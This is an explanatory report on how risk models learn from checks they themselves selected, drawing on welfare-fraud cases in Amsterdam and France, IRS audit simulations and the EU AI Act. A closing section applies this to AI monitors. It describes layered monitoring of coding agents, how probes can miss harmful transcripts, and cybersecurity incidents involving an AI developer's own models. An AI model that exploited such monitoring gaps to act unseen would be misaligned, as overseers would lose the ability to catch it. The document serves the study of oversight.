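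Weighting also fails when the reason for a check is missing from the data. In the earlier example of the neighbours' tips, every case gets a weight of 5, so the method estimates 600 violations among the women, three times the true number.

### Treating experts' agreement as a label

Officials may never investigate a certain kind of case because every experienced official can see it is harmless. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using that knowledge. Their method trains one model to predict the officials' decisions, which are recorded for every case. If this model gives a case less than a 5% chance of investigation, the method adds the case to the training data with the label "no". A second model then learns from these cases together with the real findings.

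The team tested this on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because call workers rejected few cases that consistently. The method helped on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed that data's decisions and outcomes so that confident rejections were always correct.

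The most important assumption is that experts are correct when they agree. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They added a check on whether a predicted decision reflects the habits of many officials or only one or two. The check can reveal one official's unusual habits, but not a mistaken belief shared by the whole office.

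Another reason the method fits fraud work less well than child protection is that it assumes officials leave a case alone because they expect no harm, but a fraud office skips most claims because it has too few investigators. If the city that never checks anyone under 30 treated the lack of checks as expert agreement, the new model would estimate that group's violation rate at near zero, although the true rate in that example was 10%.

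### Estimating the missing labels

Chang and Wiens fill in the missing labels with estimates instead of expert opinion. Their method starts with one model that predicts illness, trained on tested patients, and another that predicts who gets tested. It gives each untested patient a provisional label, a probability such as 0.5 rather than a yes or no, and retrains the illness model on all patients. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

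The retraining step lowers the estimate for untested patients, especially those who were most likely to be tested. If the model could fit each patient separately, one round would reduce a provisional 50% to about 35% for someone with a 90% chance of being tested, but only to about 49% for someone with a 10% chance. Real results from tested patients keep the estimates from falling towards zero. In simulations and on hospital sepsis records, the method reduced bias between groups without making the ranking of patients worse.

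The correction assumes that the recorded characteristics are enough to predict illness and that group membership affects only who gets tested. It also treats test results as correct, which would be a strong assumption for the Dutch childcare findings. For people with no chance of being tested, the provisional label does not change, so the final figure is just the first model's extrapolation.

### Reporting a range

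An agency unwilling to make any of these assumptions can report the full range of answers consistent with its data. For the agency that flagged 400 of 10,000 claims and found 100 frauds, the other 9,600 claims could include anywhere from 0 to 9,600 frauds. The base rate is therefore between 1% and 97%, and the miss rate is between 0% and 99%.

Assumptions narrow the range, and readers can see how much each one narrows it. If unflagged claims are on average no riskier than flagged ones, they contain at most 2,400 frauds. This lowers the maximum base rate to 25% but the maximum miss rate only to 96%. If outside evidence puts the base rate at no more than 8%, the agency missed at most 700 of 800 frauds, or 88%.

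Even with ranges this wide, we can still compare some models. If two models flag the same uninvestigated claims, they make the same errors on those claims, whether or not the claims are fraudulent, so the investigated claims alone determine which model is more accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop a far more general test in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They measure accuracy by the share of cases a model misclassifies, and fairness by how close the two groups' selection rates are, which can be calculated without labels. The test assumes nothing about how cases were chosen for investigation, and it can sometimes establish that a model is worse than it needs to be. In that case, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

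Getting one answer instead of a range requires assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to have committed fraud whether or not anyone checked them, and that everyone had some chance of being checked. Inverse-probability weighting requires the same two assumptions. The work is still theoretical, and software and applications are in development.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

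Amsterdam tested a correction on live welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check) to take over the first screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

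The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports.

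The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model show how much a judgment of fairness depends on the measure used. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
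| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Missed, among people worth investigating | 56% | 41% |

Amsterdam chose the second row as its standard to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that standard, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Yet flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they erred the other way, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

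### Reweighting to remove bias

To correct the model, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. These weights had a different purpose from inverse-probability weights. One common formula takes the number of cases a cell would contain if nationality and label were unrelated, and divides it by the number it does contain. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
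|---|---|---|
| Western, 600 cases | 270 cases, weight 1.13 | 330 cases, weight 0.89 |
| Non-Western, 400 cases | 240 cases, weight 0.85 | 160 cases, weight 1.23 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy; afterwards, 51% of each group are. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions. These weights make the rates equal, whereas inverse-probability weights are meant to recover the true rates, even if they differ. Equalizing the rates removes an error if the original difference came from biased caseworkers, but introduces one if the difference was real. The city could not tell from past investigations which was the case.

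*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting may work when the aim is equal selection rates and one group gets too many positive predictions while another gets too few. In other cases it can do harm, especially to small groups with higher true rates, and the harm doesn't show up in overall accuracy or a comparison of selection rates. The paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

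In Amsterdam, the weights worked as the city wanted on the earlier applications. Almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the weights widened that difference. The city later said it had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

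### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. In *Researchworthiness*, its public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, the city promised more equal treatment and fewer needless investigations. Instead, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

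The reversal could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 1,600 applicants, half of them women, a gap of that size between the sexes would appear by chance about one time in ten. In its evaluation, the city judged the bias analysis inconclusive, according to openresearch.amsterdam. Still, the pilot did not support the claim that reweighting had made the model fair.

The accounts also differ on whether the model worked. In the city's evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags. Lighthouse, using totals the city supplied, found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. The model replaced the old process during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants.

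In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

### Designers and recipients

Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, concluded that the city should not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

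In March 2022, before any results were in, the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. The council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, considered age a discriminatory risk factor, and the city removed it. Its broader objection was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed with Berkers that the old process also discriminated, and told Pulitzer Center that the council had always said so.

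Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the correction itself, arguing that weights that balance nationality may leave migrant women worse off, and weights that help migrant women may fail those in certain postcodes. Group sizes support his objection. Five yes-or-no characteristics would divide 1,600 applications into 32 groups averaging 50 each, too few to measure a moderate difference in error rates.

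### What Amsterdam could have repaired

Flagging too many applications was the easiest fault to fix. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If half the training cases and 7% of ordinary applications were worth investigating, the odds formula converts that score to about a 9% chance that an application was worth investigating. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only applications that were more likely than not to be worth investigating. These figures are rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true share, but Lighthouse also concluded that a higher threshold would have solved this problem.

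The city could have discovered the effect on parents from data it already had, and might have reduced it with different weights, though another group would have been somewhat worse off. The subjective labels would have taken more work. Without any new investigations, the city could have had several employees independently judge the same old files to see how often they disagreed. But this would not have exposed a prejudice they all shared, or recovered facts that the original investigator never looked for.

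To choose the right weights for nationality, the city needed to know how often Dutch and non-Dutch applicants made serious errors, including those whom caseworkers had approved. The pilot could not provide this information because only flagged applications went automatically to enforcement staff for a second look. The rest followed the ordinary route unless an income caseworker referred them. Checking a random sample of the unflagged applications would have provided the missing labels.

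## Random checks and what they cost

An agency that adds random checks can check risky claims often and ordinary claims rarely, as long as it sets each claim's chance of being checked in advance, records it, and keeps it above zero. The agency then knows each claim's weight exactly and doesn't have to estimate it from old files.

Suppose an agency sorts 10,000 claims by risk score, checks half of the high-risk ones and checks one in fifty of the rest.

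| | High-risk claims | Low-risk claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a check | 50% | 2% | |
| Checks | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| Weight of each fraud found | 2 | 50 | |
| Estimated frauds | 200 | 450 | 650 |

An estimated 6.5% of claims are fraudulent. The high-risk group accounted for 92% of the frauds found, but the low-risk group contains an estimated 69% of all frauds because it has nine times as many claims. The scores are still informative, since 20% of high-risk claims are fraudulent, compared with 5% of low-risk claims.

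The weights work because each fraudulent claim adds 1 to the estimate on average, whatever its chance of being checked. A fraudulent claim with a 2% chance adds 50 if the agency draws it and nothing if it doesn't, which averages 0.02 × 50 = 1. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is right on average even if the risk scores are worthless, but a single estimate can be far off. With only nine frauds found in 180 checks of low-risk claims, the true number among all low-risk claims could plausibly be from about 200 to 840.

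The agency finds fewer frauds when it gathers this information. If it had made the 180 low-risk checks on high-risk claims instead, it would have found about 36 frauds rather than 9. To estimate the total as precisely as possible with 680 checks, it would make about 565 of them on low-risk claims. The margin of error would shrink by about 40%, but the agency would find about 51 frauds instead of 109.

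If the agency checks a claim only because of a tip-off, it has to leave that claim out of the estimate, because nobody knows what chance the claim had of being selected. A claim drawn by lot counts even if a neighbour has also reported it. Inspectors must not swap a claim they have drawn for a more promising one, because that would also make the chance of selection unknown. A model trained on the checks needs the weights too, because frauds make up 16% of the 680 checked claims, which need not be their share of all claims.

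### A simulation with American tax returns

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured this trade-off on real tax data. The team, which included IRS staff, treated the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Examiners had audited every one of these returns, so the researchers knew what auditing any subset of them would have found.

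A simulated tax agency could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns each year. A model predicted the extra tax due on each return from 500 pieces of information, mostly entries on the return. Audit results arrived a year late, so the agency chose its first two years of audits at random. Every year it also had to estimate the average underreported tax across all returns. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times, each with a different 80% of the data.

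The researchers compared several ways of choosing the 600 returns. Greedy selection takes the returns with the highest predicted underreporting. Part-random selection picks some returns at random and fills the remaining places with the highest predictions. With either method, the agency can estimate average underreporting by applying its model to every return. With part-random selection, it can instead estimate the average from the randomly chosen returns alone.

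Adaptive bin sampling, the team's own method, picks nearly every return at random but favours those with high predictions. It converts the predictions into scores and groups returns with similar scores into bins. It then draws a bin, with a chance proportional to the bin's average score, and picks a return from it at random. Suppose three bins hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 returns, with average scores of 1, 3 and 6. Of 600 audits, about 60 go to the first bin, 180 to the second and 360 to the third. A return's chance of an audit is therefore about 1%, 6% or 36%, depending on its bin, and the agency can weight the results accordingly. One setting controls how steeply the chances rise with the prediction, and another guarantees each bin a minimum.

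| Method | Underreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Part-random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Part-random, estimate from the random audits | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
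| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The average error over repeated runs shows whether a method consistently errs in one direction. Adaptive bin sampling has no such systematic error, and its 0.4% average error over 20 runs is due to chance. It found 5% less tax than greedy selection, a difference that could also be due to chance. Choosing every audit at random cost 71% of the revenue.

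An estimate with no systematic error can still be far from the truth. The spread is a standard deviation, so with adaptive bins set for revenue, roughly one run in three would miss the truth by more than 31%. Combining systematic error and spread (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of about 19% for greedy selection and about 10% for part-random selection with the model's estimate. By that measure, adding some random audits and using the model's estimate was the best trade-off in the table.

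Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. They have good reason, since the researchers could measure the bias only because they knew the truth about every return, which a real agency does not. An agency that selects returns with known probabilities can calculate its margin of error from its own sample and reduce it by averaging results over several years, but averaging does not remove bias.

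### Why greedy selection did well

In the insurance simulation by Revelas and colleagues, always checking the top-ranked claim left the model with permanently wrong weights. But the same greedy approach raised the most revenue when used to select tax returns. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident. The model made mistakes, the mix of returns changed from year to year, and many of the returns it audited resembled those that a random draw would have chosen.

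The simulation's design also helped greedy selection. The model started with two years of random audits, and auditing 600 of about 10,000 returns reached well down its ranking. The IRS audited about half a percent of all returns for 2014, so a purely greedy IRS would see only the very top of its ranking. The simulation also used the results of full audits, and a model can learn more from these than from the narrower audits the IRS mostly conducts. The simulated taxpayers could not learn which returns escaped attention. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may not explore enough in a larger population.

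A smaller test on census data gives some support for that warning. The researchers reused the settings from the tax simulation, but the task was to identify people with high incomes from other facts about them. Part-random selection found more high earners when it made more of its choices at random, scoring 314 with 40% random choices and 244 with 20%. Adaptive bin sampling scored over 430.

### Checks made in order to learn

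In machine learning, exploration means choosing a case in order to learn from the result. Suppose a check costs €100, and an agency thinks there is a one in five chance that checks on a new group of claimants would recover €240 each, and a four in five chance that they would recover €40. The expected recovery is €80, so a single check loses €20 on average. Fifty checks, at an expected loss of €1,000, would probably show which figure is right. If checks recover €240 each, the agency gains €140 on every later one.

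How long an agency should continue random checks depends on how much it values future gains. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies this question for a single group whose members all look alike. If later gains count for less than present ones, the best policy selects people readily at first, becomes stricter as results come in, and may stop selecting them permanently. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of selecting people. Both results assume that the group's true rate never changes. Fraud rates do change, so stopping permanently is riskier in practice than in the model.

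An agency can also audit cases where its model's predictions are uncertain. Henderson and colleagues tried this by adding a bonus to returns for which parts of their model gave different predictions. Audits chosen this way found $42.4 million, slightly less than greedy selection, and targeted high earners more often. The amounts high earners owe are hard to predict, so the differences between predictions may reflect natural variation that further audits would not remove.

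*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) adds a limit on mistakes. Its method uses the model's predictions only for kinds of people whose outcomes it has observed often enough. It samples some of the others for exploration, while keeping the expected share of wrong selections below a cap in every round. Suppose 60% of a model's 1,000 flags are wrong and the agency sets the cap at 65%. The agency could then add about 143 exploratory checks even if none of them found anything, since 743 wrong selections out of 1,143 is 65%. On standard income and credit datasets, the method found more of the right people in every group, though its overall performance was slightly lower.

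Keswani and colleagues mostly discuss lending, where the bank bears much of the cost of a mistaken exploratory loan. The same mathematics applies to fraud checks, but the claimant bears the burden of a mistaken check.

### Objections to random checks

Critics object that random audits burden honest people. In the worked example, 171 of the 180 low-risk checks fall on honest claimants, with no suspicion to justify them, but so do 400 of the 500 high-risk checks. The fair comparison is between the additional honest people checked under a random scheme and those who would keep being checked because of a badly aimed model. In the tax simulation, adaptive bin sampling produced about seven more fruitless audits a year than greedy selection, out of 600, while choosing everyone at random produced about 100 more.

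A lottery also spreads the chance of a check over everyone, whereas a model can send investigators back to the same groups year after year. The burden is still unequal, because a missed letter harms a family living on benefits more than a family with savings. An agency can make the check milder by continuing payments while it looks, telling people that they were drawn by lot, and not treating silence as fraud. In their targeted cases, the Dutch and American agencies instead delayed payments or withheld refunds while they checked.

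The second complaint is lost revenue, but the simulation suggests that the loss is small if the random share is small. Many American agencies need some random checks anyway, because federal law requires them to estimate their improper payments. Government guidance from 2018 specified a margin of error of three percentage points or better, though later guidance gives agencies more discretion. For an error rate near 20%, a simple random sample of about 680 cases would achieve that margin.

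Small samples are a harder problem. If a group makes up 7% of claimants, those 680 checks would include only about 48 of its members. The agency can check small groups at a higher rate and give each of those checks less weight, or it can pool several years of data. Neither method helps much with rare offences. If one claim in 1,000 involves a stolen identity, the agency will find about six cases in 6,000 random checks, which is too few to train a model on. To catch such schemes, it still needs tips, data matching and investigators who follow leads.

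### France's model and its random labels

France has gone further than most countries in building a model from random checks. Its national family benefits fund, Cnaf, oversees local offices that pay 13.8 million households. Since January 2026 the offices have used a new version of the DMDE risk model, which Cnaf trained on 12,000 files from its random checks for 2022 and 2023, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Cnaf randomly checks 6,000 files a year, about one household in 2,300, and the national audit court examines whether the sample is representative.

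The model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 through an error lasting at least six months. In the random sample, 18% of files had such an overpayment. This is different from fraud, which requires intent. Only 7% of the checks that the previous version prompted in 2024 led to a finding of fraud.

In the part of the DMDE model that covers recent months, a household receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits has 2.9 times the odds of one receiving less than €200. Receiving more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies the odds by 2.6 compared with receiving none. Because these effects multiply, a household with both has about 7.5 times the odds of an otherwise identical one with neither. An income of at least twice the minimum wage multiplies the odds by 0.4. Cnaf left out nationality, sex and address. It also left out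 earlier checks and most records of contact with the office, which had dominated an early Rotterdam model.

The model prompts less than 1% of Cnaf's checks, as Cnaf stresses, but 92% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic corrections from data exchanges. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) puts the model's share of the checks that staff carried out at 6.5%. The model also accounted for 46% of the on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

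Single parents are overrepresented among the high scores, according to figures in Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of its ethics committee. In the random sample, 31% of single parents had a long overpayment, against 18% of all households. They accounted for 27% of the long and large overpayments, which implies that they are about 16% of households. But they made up 43% of the top 5% of scores, or 40% in the part of the model for recent months. Under the previous version of the model, they made up 49% of the top 1%.

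Even when a ranking's scores are accurate, a group with a higher average risk usually makes up a larger share of the list towards the top. The working group expected single parents to receive about half of the checks if the offices checked 1% of households. On those figures, a single parent would be about five times as likely as anyone else to face a check, though their risk of overpayment was only about twice as high.

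Cnaf's case differs from Rotterdam's because its labels come from random checks, which show that single parents really do have more overpayments. Removing family type from the model has not changed much. Cnaf's *Modèle DMDE 2018* lists single parenthood as an input that multiplied the odds by 1.7 compared with couples with children. The new version has no such input, yet single parents still make up 43% of the top 5% in the part covering the months before the recent reform of income declarations.

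Labels from random checks don't resolve the question of what the model should predict. With a threshold of €600 over six months, a household that receives €1,400 a month falls in the target group if 7% of its payment is wrong, while a household on €90 a month would reach it only if the whole payment were wrong for seven months. The target also ignores underpayments, although a quarter of the money that checks corrected in 2024 was owed to claimants. Cnaf replies that only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. The working group could not find out how a €1,000 threshold would change who scores highly, because Cnaf would have had to build another model to test it.

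Cnaf also freezes the model for several years so that the results of its checks cannot feed back into it. This breaks the loop, but the data become outdated. The previous version ran from late 2019 until the end of 2025 on data from October 2015 to March 2017, and did not reflect two later benefit reforms. The new one uses files from before March 2023, although employers' data now fill in many claimants' income declarations, a change Cnaf had to adjust for. Cnaf could avoid both the feedback loop and outdated data by retraining the model on each new year of random checks and leaving out the targeted ones, much as the IRS does for its main audit score.

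Some critics want to give up targeting altogether. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed that offices choose whom to check at random when there is no sign of fraud, ignoring income, family situation and benefits. If the rate in the random sample still held, about 18% of such checks would find a long and large overpayment. Cnaf points out that households with no income would face more checks than they do now, since they have little income to declare wrongly. It plans to compare the model's results with those of a random draw and of a simple list of the households that receive the most. The model would be hard to defend if it barely beat that list.

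### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked France's highest administrative court in October 2024 to overturn Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the algorithm. One of their arguments relies on European data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) argues that the same applies to Cnaf's risk score, while Cnaf answers that staff decide whom to check.

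According to the minutes of the ethics working group, 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more under the previous version were still unchecked after a year, so a high score did not automatically lead to a check. But the minutes also show that staff work through files in descending order of score and checked almost all of those in the top 1%.

The claimants also allege discrimination, arguing that the model treats people less favourably whenever a protected characteristic raises their score. Cnaf replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. That reply is incomplete, because information needed to calculate a payment may not be needed to choose whom to investigate. Cnaf's random checks support a better argument, that the differences in overpayments are real. The court would still have to decide whether those differences justify such a large difference in checks.

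Cnaf released the new model's source code on 15 January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomes the release but says that transparency is not enough, and calls for the case to go to the EU's Court of Justice. Later in January, according to La Quadrature du Net, the claimants reported that the written phase was about to close and that they expected a public hearing in the spring.

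### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they come into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any loops that arise. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits.

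The clause does not mention random checks, but a benefits agency with no labels from outside a feedback loop would struggle to show that it had controlled the loop. The clause also does not clearly cover every loop. A frozen model such as Cnaf's does not continue to learn. The clause would more clearly apply to the Dutch childcare model, which the agency re-estimated every month. An agency that builds a new model each year from its own findings, as Rotterdam did, could argue that no single version learns while in use. Article 10 partly closes that gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

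These duties were due to apply to the uses on the Act's list from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

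## How AI monitors get their labels

AI monitors check other AI systems for harmful outputs or actions. They can enter the same kind of feedback loop as fraud models if people review only what one monitor flagged and the developer trains the next monitor on the reviewers' verdicts.

### From transcript to training example

Suppose a company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) produce a million transcripts a month, 100 of them harmful. A monitor gives each transcript a risk score, as Rotterdam's model did for each welfare recipient. The company passes the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts to a more capable model, which clears 900 and sends the other 100 to human reviewers, who confirm 60 as harmful. This review corresponds to a fraud investigation, and its verdicts are the labels. The company adds the 60 confirmed cases to its training data as "harmful"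 and the other 940 as "harmless", then trains the next monitor.

If every verdict is right, the hit rate is 6% and the miss rate 40%. But the company doesn't know that 40 harmful transcripts remain among the 999,000 that nobody checked. If it labels all of these "harmless", 40 of the 100 harmful transcripts will have the wrong label, and the next monitor could learn to ignore whatever they have in common. The company might still think this is safe, because only one in 25,000 of these labels would be wrong.

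In March 2026, OpenAI was using a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read the finished sessions of its internal coding agents and send suspicious ones to people, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By October, it had four automated layers before the human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow. If each layer examines only what the previous one escalates, a person never sees a transcript that the probes scored low.

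Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a system in which the probe classifies cases with very high or very low scores and a larger language model classifies the rest. The larger model handled only about 8% of cases, and the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. A fraud office, by contrast, investigates the cases with the highest scores. Labels from the larger model would correct the probe's errors on cases with intermediate scores, but not its errors on cases with very high or very low scores.

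Some monitors also block an output immediately instead of checking it later. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers both kinds of monitoring of the company's internal use. When a monitor stops an answer halfway, nobody sees the rest, much as a bank never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Unlike the bank, the developer can run the same request again in a closed test and let the model finish.

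### Random and selected samples at OpenAI

As early as 2022, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues) described an OpenAI classifier that learns partly from texts selected using its own scores. The classifier detects text that is sexual, hateful or violent, or that involves harassment or self-harm. The researchers drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest version of the classifier. They then gave human annotators some texts chosen at random, some from those scoring above a threshold, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

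Active learning means choosing examples for what a model can learn from them. Choosing examples by a threshold is like a fraud agency flagging cases, while choosing them at random is like the agency's random checks and keeps part of the data representative of real traffic.

OpenAI could not rely on random samples alone because harmful text was rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. France's family benefits fund got about 2,200 examples of long and large overpayments from 12,000 random checks, while the same number of random OpenAI prompts would contain about two hateful threats. Active learning captured up to 22 times as many undesired texts as random sampling and improved the classifier's performance on rare categories by up to ten times.

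Markov and colleagues then made the selection more varied by sampling groups of texts with similar metadata in proportion to the square root of each group's size. A group of 10,000 texts would therefore get ten times the weight of a group of 100, instead of a hundred times. As a result, the labelled texts no longer matched the proportions in real traffic. To estimate how common each kind of harm was, OpenAI would have had to undo these weights or use only the random texts.

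The company also checked its annotators' work. For each category, auditors reread ten texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. Purely random audits would have revealed little, since nearly all the texts were harmless and easy to label. The second ten could include harmful texts that an annotator had labelled harmless, but the audit could not catch any that the classifier had also missed.

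### Examples made on purpose

A monitor's developers can produce harmful examples themselves, which a benefits agency can hardly do with fraud. They can ask a language model to write the examples, or use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. The resulting labels don't depend on what an earlier monitor flagged, so they can break the feedback loop.

Anthropic relies heavily on this method for the classifiers that protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it generated synthetic training data from a "constitution", a written description of what the classifiers should and should not block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data again for an improved version. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*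 (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the start-up Reflection AI trained a probe for cyber misuse on more than a million labelled excerpts of agent conversations from an automated red-teaming system and outside vendors.

An example's intended purpose is not always a reliable label. OpenAI's classifier got worse when the company labelled synthetic texts by what it had asked the model to write and added twice as many of them as it had real labelled texts. Anthropic left automated red-teaming data out of some of its classifiers because the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful ones. At Reflection AI, a red-teaming program might pursue a harmful goal and get only a refusal, so Alfano and colleagues labelled each part of the conversation separately.

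Made-up examples can also leave out kinds of harm that occur in real use. Kramár and colleagues did not train their probes on long prompts, because that would have cost over ten times as much. Existing types of probe trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones. This gap in the training data is similar to Rotterdam's lack of data on people under 27. But Google DeepMind could assemble long prompts with attacks in them, measure the failure and design probes that handled them better. Rotterdam would have had to investigate more young people to find out how well its model scored them.

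In these more recent systems, real traffic is used largely to measure false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They then ran the final system alongside Anthropic's live traffic without acting on its flags, and it flagged 0.05%. This figure measures how often the system would refuse users, but not how many of those refusals would be correct.

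Kramár and colleagues used redacted user traffic as harmless examples. They also kept a random sample of long prompts for testing only and counted each flag in it as a false alarm. Treating these prompts as harmless is more defensible than labelling unchecked benefit claims "no fraud", because harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, labelling 10,000 prompts "harmless" produces one wrong label. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, labelling 10,000 claims "no fraud" produces 500.

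### Judging old transcripts again

Rereading an old claim file will rarely reveal undeclared earnings, because the file contains what the claimant declared. A transcript, however, records most of what an AI system wrote and did, so a company that has kept it can have a better model judge it years later. The company can also recover the activations by running the recorded text through the original model again, as Alfano and colleagues did.

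Anthropic did this in 2026 while investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. Its first search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found them only in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This second search found all four incidents again.

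The search covered 481 million transcripts, far more than the number of claims a benefits agency could reinvestigate, but it was still selective. Claude read less than 2% of the transcripts, so it would have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs. A search like this also misses any transcripts that the company doesn't know about or leaves out. After the incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring of finished sessions to most other forms of internal agent use, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

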